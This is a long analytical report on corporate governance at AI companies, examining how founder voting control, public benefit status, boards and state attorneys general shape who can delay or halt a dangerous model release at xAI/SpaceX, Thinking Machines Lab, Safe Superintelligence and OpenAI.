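Investors objected before the listing. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large asset owners, wrote to Musk and the board in a letter dated June 9, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Officials including the comptrollers of New York State and New York City also signed it. They wanted one vote per share or, failing that, an end to Class B's extra votes within seven years unless each class voted to keep them. They also asked for a board at least two-thirds independent, an independent chair or lead director, and the removal of both the arbitration clause and the ban on class actions.

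The council put Musk's voting power after the listing at 88.4%, which conflicts with SpaceX's figures. That number matches the votes of all Class B holders combined after the underwriters took their extra shares, so the council may have attributed the whole class's votes to Musk. He has a majority by any of these figures, so the discrepancy does not affect the argument.

SpaceX went ahead largely as planned. Its *Amended and Restated Bylaws of Space Exploration Technologies Corp*, filed in June, contain the Texas limits on derivative suits and shareholder proposals and the article on arbitration and jury trials.

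Defenders of such control usually argue that it frees a founder from investors who care mostly about the next quarter's results. Joel Shulman, whose fund ERShares invests in SpaceX, told Reuters that he would rather have Musk "making these decisions and be in control". The council itself accepted that founder-led companies can create substantial value. SpaceX tells investors that it may fund long-term projects even when it could earn more in the short term elsewhere.

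The argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to AI safety. If fixing a dangerous model took six months and cost $5 billion in sales, the chief executive of an ordinary listed company might worry about a shareholder revolt. Musk could accept the loss and keep his job. No investor could force xAI to release the model, and Texas law would protect him from most lawsuits over the delay.

But the same protection applies if Musk releases the model. When a founder controls a company, its safety policy depends on the founder's judgment, and outsiders cannot correct it. A public benefit clause would not have solved this problem, because such clauses achieve little in court, but it would have given Musk a stated purpose to be measured against. Without one, SpaceX's shareholders and the public have only his word, which is not binding because he can change it at any time.

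The council's reforms would not necessarily have made xAI safer either. With one vote per share, Musk would have about 46% of the votes, and the other shareholders could outvote him only if nearly all of them agreed. Most of them bought SpaceX shares to make money, so they might restrain Musk if a reckless release threatened the share price, but they might also press a cautious chief executive to move faster. The independent directors would have helped more, since they could have questioned management about test results without fearing immediate dismissal by one person.

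### What the stock market listing added

Listing did give outsiders more information, because SpaceX now publishes audited accounts that include xAI. As a private company, xAI never had to make its finances public. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026, and it says its AI business has been expensive and unprofitable since it began. Readers can therefore see how much commercial pressure xAI is under, but the audits don't cover the safety of its models. SpaceX also warned that it had not yet fully tested its internal financial controls.

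The prospectus also contains risk factors, the warnings a company must give investors about what might go wrong. SpaceX acknowledges that it may not find or fix every problem with its AI before harm occurs, and that people have used such technology for cyberattacks and to spread harmful content. It also says it has faced investigations and lawsuits over Grok's output. These warnings are more candid than most marketing, but they are general and do not include test results for any particular model. They also make it harder for an investor to claim later that SpaceX concealed the danger.

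SpaceX is also liable for false statements in the documents it used to sell its shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If SpaceX had told investors that its models had passed a safety test they had failed, and the share price fell when the truth came out, those investors might recover their losses. But the law does not stop a company from taking a risk that it has accurately disclosed.

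The Council of Institutional Investors warned that this right could soon become hard to use. Investors must show that their shares came from the registered offering, and they can't easily do so once other shares enter the market. Early investors commonly have to wait 180 days to sell, but SpaceX let many of its early investors sell up to 20% of their shares soon after its second-quarter results and further portions from the 70th day. Someone who bought shares on the exchange this autumn would probably struggle to prove where they came from. The ban on class actions would make even a good claim expensive to bring.

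SpaceX planned only two board committees for its stock market listing, and neither has AI safety among its stated duties. Glein and Jurvetson were to form the audit committee, with a third member joining within a year. That committee oversees the accounts, the auditors and legal compliance. It also reviews new deals between SpaceX and its insiders, such as any further equipment leases from Valor. Ehrenpreis, Gracias and Nosek were to form the other committee, which handles pay and nominations.

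SpaceX's full board currently oversees the company's most significant risks in general terms and leaves identifying and managing them to executives, who report to Musk. The board could give its audit committee a role in AI safety, or set up a separate committee, without asking shareholders. Such a committee could require xAI to send it test results before every major release, so at least some directors would learn of a danger in time. It would still depend on Musk's consent, because he could replace its members.

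## Does Mira Murati's voting control at Thinking Machines Lab protect safety?

Mira Murati can reportedly outvote the entire board of Thinking Machines Lab, whereas Elon Musk controls SpaceX's board by choosing its members. Her vote would let her hold back a dangerous model even if every other director wanted to sell it, or release one over their objections. No known term of her control mentions safety.

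Thinking Machines is a private company, and the details of Murati's voting control come from press reports, which are worth checking against its charter. If the company is a Delaware corporation, as most venture-backed startups are, only the charter can give a director extra votes.

### Five votes out of nine

In spring 2025 the technology news outlet The Information reported that Murati was close to raising $2 billion from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Documents seen by potential investors gave her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), citing the same outlet, reports that the founding team would hold shares with 100 times the votes of ordinary ones. The company declined to comment.

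These reports described a deal that had not yet closed. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that by late June the company had raised close to $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion before the investment. The valuation matched the earlier account, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that the voting terms also stayed the same.

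If the board has four directors besides Murati, they cast four votes and she casts five. Adding directors would not let the others outvote her, because her votes increase with the size of the board. With eight other directors, she would cast nine of the 17 votes. Greg Sands, a venture capitalist, told Garfinkle that this solves a familiar problem for founders, who can be outnumbered as investors gain board seats with each funding round.

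Garfinkle noted that Murati might choose not to vote, leaving the decision to the other directors. They might still need her to attend. When a Delaware charter gives directors unequal votes, the law bases a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid meeting) on the number of votes the attending directors hold, rather than the number of directors. Unless the company's rules set a lower quorum, the other directors could not hold a valid meeting without her.

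The Information reported that Murati would control decisions such as accepting an offer to buy the company, firing executives and approving their pay. Lawyers told the outlet that this degree of control was unprecedented. Her majority would presumably also carry anything else the board decides by a simple vote, such as creating a safety committee or delaying a model. She is also chief executive, so she may decide on a release without asking the board.

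Outside shareholders would struggle to replace the board. The founding team's shares carry 100 votes each, so the team needs only about 1% of all shares for a majority of shareholder votes. Investors paid $2 billion for about a sixth of the company. If the founding team kept only 30% of the shares, it would still cast almost 98% of the votes.

Those shares belong to the founding team, though, not to Murati alone. If the other holders have enough shares between them, they might be able to remove her as a director, unless they have signed their votes over to her or the charter protects her seat. The charter and the founders' agreements also determine whether people who leave keep their extra votes. If they keep them, researchers now working at OpenAI or Meta could vote on who runs a competitor.

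### A public benefit without published wording

eWeek, a technology news site, reported that Murati had set up Thinking Machines as a public benefit corporation (PBC). The company does not appear to have published a charter or any statement of what its legal public benefit is. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Privacy Notice*, which it updated in May 2026, it calls itself "Thinking Machines Lab, Inc." and describes its business as AI research and products. The name does not rule out PBC status, because Delaware lets such a company omit the term from its name if it informs the people who buy its shares.

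Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), which announces the company's first open-weight model, gives its mission as "to build AI that extends human will and judgment". If the charter contained those words, the directors would have to balance them against shareholders' returns. But the phrase describes what the company wants to make and sets no limit on risk, since a model that helped someone plan an attack would also extend that person's will.

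Any PBC status would also be easy for the founders to end. Murati could pass the board resolution alone, and the founding team could then win the shareholder vote. Raising the charter's threshold for that vote, even to 80%, would barely help, because the founding team would need just under 4% of the shares to meet it. A separate vote for holders of ordinary shares, like the one Nevada requires, would protect the status much better.

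Thinking Machines discussed safety when it released Inkling, and it sponsors outside safety research under its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions*, last updated in August 2026. That research may be useful, but it gives nobody the power to stop a release. No reported term makes Murati's control depend on passing a safety test or getting a safety committee's approval.

### Refusing investors while needing their money

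The best argument for Murati's control, as for Musk's, is that she could delay a profitable product to fix a safety problem without losing her job. She could also turn down a careless buyer, no matter how much it offered.

There is some reason to think Murati would want to use her voting control to protect safety. In May 2026, she testified under oath in Musk's suit against OpenAI that Sam Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). A month later, she argued in an interview that the AI industry had too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*).

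Her reported voting terms are hard to reconcile with that argument because they remove one such check from her own company. Her testimony also illustrates the danger, since a safety board can't review a model if the chief executive misrepresents whether it needs review. At Thinking Machines, directors who caught the chief executive doing this could not outvote her.

Murati has already turned down one offer for the company, reportedly about $1 billion from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (The Next Web, 2026). This is weak evidence that her veto matters, because investors in the 2025 round valued the company at ten times that amount and were unlikely to press her to accept.

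Murati's voting control would help less if a delay left the company short of cash. It stops investors from dismissing her, but it doesn't oblige anyone to invest again. By November 2025 the company was discussing a new round at a $50 billion valuation, which does not appear to have closed on those terms. In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a "significant investment" of undisclosed size by the chipmaker Nvidia. The two companies also agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's computing systems, starting in early 2027.

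Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that by September the company was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment. The information came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed its own investors. Nikita Statsenko reported for the Russian business site RB.RU that the company was still preparing a $5 billion round in early November.

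At that valuation, Nvidia's half of the $5 billion round would buy it roughly 6% of the company, on top of what it already owns. If its shares carried one vote each, the founding team could easily outvote it. But Nvidia would hold more than the 2% that a shareholder needs to sue over the public benefit of a private Delaware PBC, if Thinking Machines is one. A 2% stake would cost about $900 million after the round, so few other shareholders could sue alone. However, Nvidia sells the company its computing systems and would have little commercial reason to insist on a slower release.

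No change to Murati's voting terms appears to have become public by early December 2026. A change would most likely come during a new funding round. Garfinkle wrote that founders have to keep earning such provisions, and that investors in later rounds ask for more traditional terms if a company's performance is mediocre. Murati could reject those terms only if she could find the money elsewhere or manage without it.

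Don Butler, another venture capitalist, told Garfinkle that investors might accept so little control because they could expect a company like Microsoft to pay one or two billion dollars for the team if the business failed. Their preferred shares would probably let them recover their money, so the deal gave them a cheap chance of owning part of the next Google. Levine (2025), in *The Perfect AI Startup*, made a similar point about AI labs in general and guessed that their researchers were worth at least $10 million each. On this reasoning, Murati's bargaining power depends partly on keeping her researchers.

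### When the founder is wrong

Nnamdi Okike, an investor at 645 Ventures, told Garfinkle that a vote like Murati's "invalidates the core function of the board", because the other directors no longer have a real say in major decisions. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings was less concerned, saying that such terms sometimes only formalize the control a founder already has. Stevens is probably right about many startups in their first year. But a board that can outvote its founder can at least stop deferring to her after she makes a serious mistake.

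Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026 and published the model's full weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. People who download the weights can keep and modify them, so the company can't withdraw the model if it later discovers a dangerous ability. Nothing indicates that Inkling was unsafe to release, but if the other directors had thought it was, they apparently could not have stopped Murati from publishing it.

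Murati also has a financial interest in the company's products, because as a founder she presumably owns a large stake that would become more valuable if they succeeded. She has better access to test results than an outside director would have, but other directors learn of a danger only if she or her staff tell them.

Her control also depends on her remaining at the company. If the charter grants the extra votes to Murati by name, they would lapse when she left or died. The four other directors in the earlier example would then have one vote each, and investors might hold most of those seats. If the votes belong to her seat instead, her successor would inherit the power to overrule everyone else, whatever their views on safety. A founder's voting control therefore cannot support a safety commitment meant to last for decades unless the charter also specifies who succeeds the founder and what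 that person must do.

### The co-founders who left in January 2026

A dispute with Barret Zoph, her chief technology officer and co-founder, publicly tested Murati's formal power in January 2026. Veeravalli describes the dispute in *Thinking Machines Lab*, a company profile for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary. Zoph, fellow co-founder Luke Metz and researcher Sam Schoenholz told Murati they were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed that Zoph get the final say over technical decisions. Murati replied that she was unhappy with Zoph's recent productivity. The three had already been talking to both OpenAI and Meta about moving together.

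On January 14, Murati fired Zoph and, at 4:13 p.m., announced his replacement. Fifty-eight minutes later, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, announced that all three men were joining OpenAI.

Murati told her staff that the company had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to a press report cited in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Murati said little in public, and neither company gave Kahn and Goldman an on-the-record account.

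Two more researchers left on Thursday. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reported that four of the five people who left that week went to OpenAI. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had joined Meta in October, so the company lost three of its six co-founders in about four months. The American Bazaar, citing Business Insider, later reported that about 13 members of the founding team, roughly a third, had left. The Next Web described the losses as a majority of the team, which looks exaggerated.

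Murati won the argument inside the company. She kept the final say over technical decisions and used one of the powers The Information had listed to remove an executive who wanted it. But she could not use her votes to keep the three men from working for a competitor, and their departure made investors uneasy while she was trying to raise money.

Nobody involved appears to have described the dispute as one about safety. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with the company's employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money, though unclear product plans had also frustrated some staff. The episode therefore doesn't show how Murati would treat a dangerous model, but it does show how a delay could fail. If she held a model back for six months, researchers who disagreed could leave for a lab willing to move faster.

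When Meta made large offers to several of the company's researchers in the summer of 2025, all of them refused at first, Palazzolo reports in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati*. The company has grown from about 30 people at its launch to more than 150. Murati can evidently still recruit, even after losing a third of the founding team.

Researchers' freedom to leave could also restrain Murati. If she planned to release a model that her researchers thought dangerous, the threat of mass resignation might worry her more than the objections of directors she can outvote. But that threat works only if enough researchers care more about the danger than about their pay, and most of those who left in January seem to have gone for better offers.

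## What is known about who controls Safe Superintelligence?

Ilya Sutskever is chief executive of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), but the company has not publicly disclosed who sits on its board, how many votes its shares carry or who could dismiss him. Reporters learned of Mira Murati's extra votes at Thinking Machines from documents that potential investors had seen. No similar details about SSI appear to have reached the press, although investors have given or promised the company about $8 billion.

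### A promise that rests on a business plan

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. On its website, SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people. The founders wrote that their business model meant safety, security and progress were "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

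The founders did not name a legal mechanism to keep things that way. Their statement does not mention a public benefit, independent directors, a trust or a nonprofit parent. Hetzner (2024) noted in Fortune that the founders had not said whether SSI would cap its investors' profits, as OpenAI did at the time.

SSI was insulated from short-term pressure because it had nothing to sell. If its researchers found a dangerous flaw and needed six months to fix it, the delay would not reduce sales or disappoint customers. That is an advantage over xAI, which has a chatbot on the market. But the founders can change the business plan whenever they like. They also promised protection only from short-term pressure, and investors who wait ten years for a return still want one.

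The founders also planned to advance their AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. They did not say who would judge whether safety was ahead, or what would happen if that person and Sutskever disagreed.

### What public records could reveal

The "Inc." in SSI's full name means it is a corporation, and it can't be a nonprofit because it has sold shares to investors. As with Thinking Machines, its name doesn't show whether it is a public benefit corporation (PBC). The founders call SSI an American company but don't say which state it is incorporated in.

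SSI's charter would show much about who controls the company. If SSI is incorporated in Delaware, anyone can order a copy for a fee. The charter would show whether SSI has a stated public benefit purpose, what classes of shares exist, how many votes each carries and whether any class elects its own directors. It would not show private agreements in which shareholders promise to vote a certain way. No published report on who controls SSI appears to cite the charter.

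Companies that sell shares privately often file a notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form lists directors and executives, but not voting rights. A web search turns up no Form D from SSI, but a search engine can miss filings in the commission's database, and some private sales don't require the form.

SSI also has an office in Tel Aviv. If it runs that office through an Israeli subsidiary, Israel's company register should list the subsidiary's directors and owner. The owner would probably be the American parent, so the entry would not show who controls the parent.

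Sutskever has testified twice in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, in a deposition in October 2025 and at the trial in May 2026, but he does not appear to have described SSI's board or shares either time. In the deposition, CTech reported, he said he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Asked what SSI was for, he spoke of a new kind of research.

Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he still owns part of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). He would be very rich even if SSI failed, which should make it easier for him to refuse a profitable but unsafe release. But he also has a large investment in a competitor that might benefit if SSI held back. Neither fact shows how he would decide, and his stake in SSI itself is not public.

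### Meta's offer and the loss of a chief executive

Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025, and Sutskever turned it down, according to Wikiwand's *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a copy of the company's Wikipedia entry. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta that July. Sutskever took over his job and Levy became president. Startupim's *Safe Superintelligence News* reports that Meta was also acquiring a stake in the venture fund that Gross ran with the investor Nat Friedman.

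Sutskever was evidently able to keep the company independent, but it isn't clear how. He may have controlled enough votes to block a sale by himself, or the investors may have agreed with him because they had recently bought shares at a high price and hoped for a much higher one. If he relied on their agreement, a better offer or a bad year could change their minds, and nobody outside SSI knows whether he could still refuse to sell.

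Meta then hired the chief executive, Gross, without buying the company, a move no charter could have prevented. It is not public whether Gross kept any voting rights when he left for a competitor, or whether the co-founders who left Thinking Machines kept theirs.

### How much money SSI has raised, and from whom

SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. According to NeoFeed, it raised $2 billion at the 2025 valuation from investors including Greenoaks, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Andreessen Horowitz. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) reported that Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had also invested by April 2025.

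Nvidia invested again in July 2026. SSI and NVIDIA (2026) jointly announced the investment, calling it substantial but giving no figure. Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, put it at $5 billion in shares, citing a person briefed on the deal, and wrote that the companies had reached agreement within weeks.

Press reports differ on how much money SSI has raised. CTech put the total before the Nvidia deal at more than $3 billion, and Sina Finance's *NVIDIA promises to invest $5 billion in a company* (2026) put it at about $3 billion. Adding Nvidia's $5 billion gives about $8 billion. But SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), citing the data company PitchBook, gave more than $7 billion, and a month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave $7 billion.

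The lower figure may count only the $2 billion round of 2025 and Nvidia's $5 billion, and omit about $1 billion that SSI raised earlier. The best estimate is therefore about $8 billion, if Nvidia pays everything it has promised. Nvidia's latest investment would be more than 60% of that total.

Nvidia's share of SSI is much smaller than its share of the money SSI has raised, because SSI's value rose so quickly. Neither company disclosed the price. If they valued SSI at $32 billion before the investment, $5 billion would buy 5/37 of the company, or 13.5%. At $100 billion, it would buy less than 5%. Nvidia's share of the votes could be even smaller if the founders hold supervoting shares. Nvidia may or may not have received a board seat or a right to veto certain decisions.

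### Dependence on a supplier

SSI expects Nvidia's money to help it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. SSI said it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The deal gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform.

Sutskever understands this kind of dependence well. In May 2026 he told the court why OpenAI had needed investors as well as donors: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer" (WIRED, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*). Eleven weeks later, he said "a big NVIDIA computer" would let SSI scale up its own research.

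Globes expects SSI to return much of the investment to Nvidia by buying its processors. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) describes this sort of arrangement as a possible financial risk. It also affects safety, because Nvidia, as both supplier and investor, has two reasons to want SSI's research to grow. Nvidia might not be able to dismiss Sutskever if he paused a large training run, but he would need Nvidia or an equally rich backer to pay for the next one. SSI has some choice of supplier, since Google has also supplied it with chips since 2025, but Google's parent is a shareholder too.

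Nvidia invested in SSI after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", according to their joint announcement. An engineer who noticed something dangerous during that review could have raised it before the investment. However, neither company has said that the review covered safety, and a chipmaker deciding whether to invest would mainly want to know whether the research works. Nor has either said that Nvidia can continue to review the research.

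### The first model, and the plan to wait for superintelligence

In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, collected other hints, including a post by Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz about an unnamed model he had just tried. On August 26, Globes reported that Baker expected a launch by early the following week.

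No launch appears to have followed by early December. SSI itself had not announced a date, so Baker may have been wrong. The model may have needed more work, or Sutskever may have held it back because of a safety problem. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. If Sutskever did delay a dangerous model, he has received no credit for it. Outsiders also cannot see how he responds to any pressure from investors to hurry.

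Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. Abram Brown, an editor at The Information, complained in a column that Sutskever and Gross were treating the lack of a business plan as the plan, and wrote that he hoped SSI's backers would regard their money as a donation. Most of the backers cannot do that, because venture capital funds have to return their investors' money with a profit, and Nvidia and Alphabet answer to their own shareholders.

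Sutskever had already become less attached to the original plan to release nothing before superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan still had merit because it kept SSI out of day-to-day competition. But he said the company might change it, because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because there was value in powerful AI being out in the world and having an effect. He also thought that any plan would involve releasing the technology gradually.

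Gradual release would remove the protection that the founders described in 2024, because once SSI has paying customers, a six-month delay will cost it sales, as it would any other lab. Gradual release does have a serious safety argument behind it, since people can prepare better for a technology they have used. But SSI has not published any rule to replace the old plan, such as requiring someone other than the chief executive to approve each release.

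Who can stop a release may matter even more at SSI than at its competitors. Globes described speculation that SSI's model can update its own weights while reading a document. If so, the model could change after testers had approved it, and someone would need the authority to withdraw it as well as to delay its release.

### How much to infer from SSI's silence

SSI may have a strong but undisclosed restraint on Sutskever. For example, its investors' contracts could require an independent safety review, or its charter could give a safety-minded director a veto. A private company has no general duty to disclose such terms.

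The less the company says about other subjects, the less its silence on this one counts against this possibility. Suppose half of all labs have a strong restraint, and labs without one never claim to have it. Silence would then reduce the chance that a lab has a restraint from 50% to about 17% for a talkative lab that would announce one 80% of the time, but only to about 44% for a secretive lab that would announce one 20% of the time.

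SSI is secretive. In its first two years it published no notable research, and its website contained little more than the founding statement. Its silence about control is therefore weaker evidence that no restraint exists than the same silence would be from OpenAI. Still, SSI would have reason to disclose a restraint if it had one. It recruits researchers who care about safety, and a strong safeguard would help attract them. Competitors would also learn nothing about how to train a model from a list of directors and their powers.

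A private restraint could bind Sutskever in a limited sense, if investors could enforce it in court. But the investors share in the profits, and they and SSI could agree to drop the term once it became expensive. When xAI gave up its public benefit status, it had to file the change with Nevada, and the public still took fifteen months to notice. If SSI's safeguard is in a private contract, its removal might leave no public record.

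## Can OpenAI's nonprofit parent overrule its business?

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has the legal power to overrule the business. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the for-profit company's directors, and the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety measures or halt a release. These powers are public, while any restraints on Ilya Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence are not, and California's attorney general can go to court to enforce them at OpenAI. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. An earlier board with similar powers dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and lost control within days.

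### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business, a limited liability company. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so its directors chose their own successors and no investor could vote them out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. A simple majority of them could dismiss the chief executive.

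Two of the board's six members, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran the company. The other four were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On Friday, November 17, those four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigned as president the same day.

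Investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. The board refused, and on Sunday night it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to move, and they accused the directors of telling managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Murati signed the letter, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

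Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and the technology executive Bret Taylor became chair. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when the law firm WilmerHale finished reviewing the dismissal for the new board. The review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI published a summary but kept the full report private, and people involved still disagree about what happened.

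### What the crisis shows about control over safety

The four directors dismissed Sam Altman, a popular chief executive, without a public explanation, which gave the staff a grievance and no reason to accept the decision. An order to hold back a dangerous model would have been easier to enforce, but the directors never gave one, so the crisis did not test whether a board could do it. If they had delayed one product for six months and published test results showing why, many employees might have supported them, and Altman would still have had his job.

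The review's distinction between trust and safety is less reassuring than it sounds, because a board cannot control safety if it cannot trust what the chief executive tells it. Most of what directors know about a model comes from management. Murati testified in Musk's suit that Altman had misled her about a safety review, the kind of information directors rely on management for. At the same trial, Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman both suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, Piedmont Exedra reported.

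The crisis shows that a board's legal right to dismiss the chief executive may give it little power if the staff can leave together and a rich company will hire them. No court reversed the directors' decision, and Microsoft had no legal vote on it. The directors gave way because OpenAI would have had almost nobody left to run it.

### What California and Delaware required in 2025

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, also reviewed it. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California, so both could have challenged the plan in court. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The two attorneys general obtained further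 commitments before declining to object in October 2025.

The Foundation received about 26% of the new company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, and does not depend on the size of its stake. As long as the Foundation holds those shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. The Foundation would keep these powers even if new investors reduced its stake to 5%.

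The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before it changes its public benefit, sells itself or any material assets, or issues more Class N shares. The company also needs approval to create shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for another class. Its mission must be identical to the nonprofit's.

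On safety and security, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the duty of an ordinary PBC's directors, who must balance those interests against the public benefit. If fixing a dangerous model would cost $5 billion in sales, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that loss when deciding what to do.

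A director who wanted to release the model could still argue that doing so would serve OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. OpenAI needs money to pursue that mission, and the director might say that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead or leave OpenAI's safety research underfunded. A court would find it hard to tell whether the director sincerely believed this or was making an excuse. OpenAI has also not said publicly which decisions count as safety and security matters, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups. One of the groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also uncovered xAI's change of status.

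The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's. The agreement confirms that the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company and the Foundation also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

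Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the resulting structure a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to the nonprofit's charitable mission. CalMatters asked OpenAI for details of how it would preserve the Foundation's independence and got no answer.

### Who can enforce the terms, and who can change them

California's attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI has accepted that court's authority. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, so it is harder to drop than xAI's public benefit status, which the company's shareholders ended on their own.

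Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings made similar commitments a condition of her decision, and OpenAI must tell her office in advance about significant changes in its governance. The California agreement applies only to its two parties and gives the beneficiaries no right to sue.

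| Term | Who can enforce it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation chooses the company's directors | The Foundation; California's attorney general | The Foundation consents to a charter amendment after giving California 21 days' notice, or gives up its Class N shares |
| Safety decisions consider only the mission | The Foundation, by replacing directors; California's attorney general | The company amends its charter; the 21-day notice clause does not name this rule |
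| The SSC can halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract with the company; California's attorney general | The Foundation's board changes the committee's authority after notifying California |
| The SSC's chair stays off the company's board | California's attorney general | OpenAI and California agree to change it |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | California's attorney general | OpenAI and California agree to change it |

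California's attorney general mostly has a right to advance notice. The Foundation would have to give the state at least 21 days' notice, with all the material facts, before letting another company take control of OpenAI. The state could demand more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But the agreement does not require the state's approval, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade a judge that the Foundation was breaking charity law or its promises. The agreement also leaves any decision to give up the Class N shares to the Foundation's board.

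The mission-only rule may not be fully protected. California must receive notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or a material cut in the rights of Class N shares. Deleting the sentence that excludes shareholders' interests would not clearly count as either. The attorney general could argue, with a good case, that OpenAI had agreed its charter would contain the rule. OpenAI's lawyers might answer that the agreement only described the charter as it stood in October 2025.

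OpenAI must also give California advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but the agreement doesn't say how far in advance. It also doesn't set a penalty for any breach. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply, but an order issued a month after a dangerous release would be of limited use.

Attorneys general own no shares in OpenAI, so they depend less on its profits than any investor would. But they are elected politicians with other work, and California benefits when OpenAI grows. According to the agreement's preamble, the company contributes thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year to the state's economy. The agreement's first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California.

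### Directors who sit on both boards

Until September 2026, every Foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter was also a director of the company. Altman and Taylor sit on both boards. If the Foundation considered dismissing the company's directors for ignoring a danger, most of those voting would be voting on their own dismissal.

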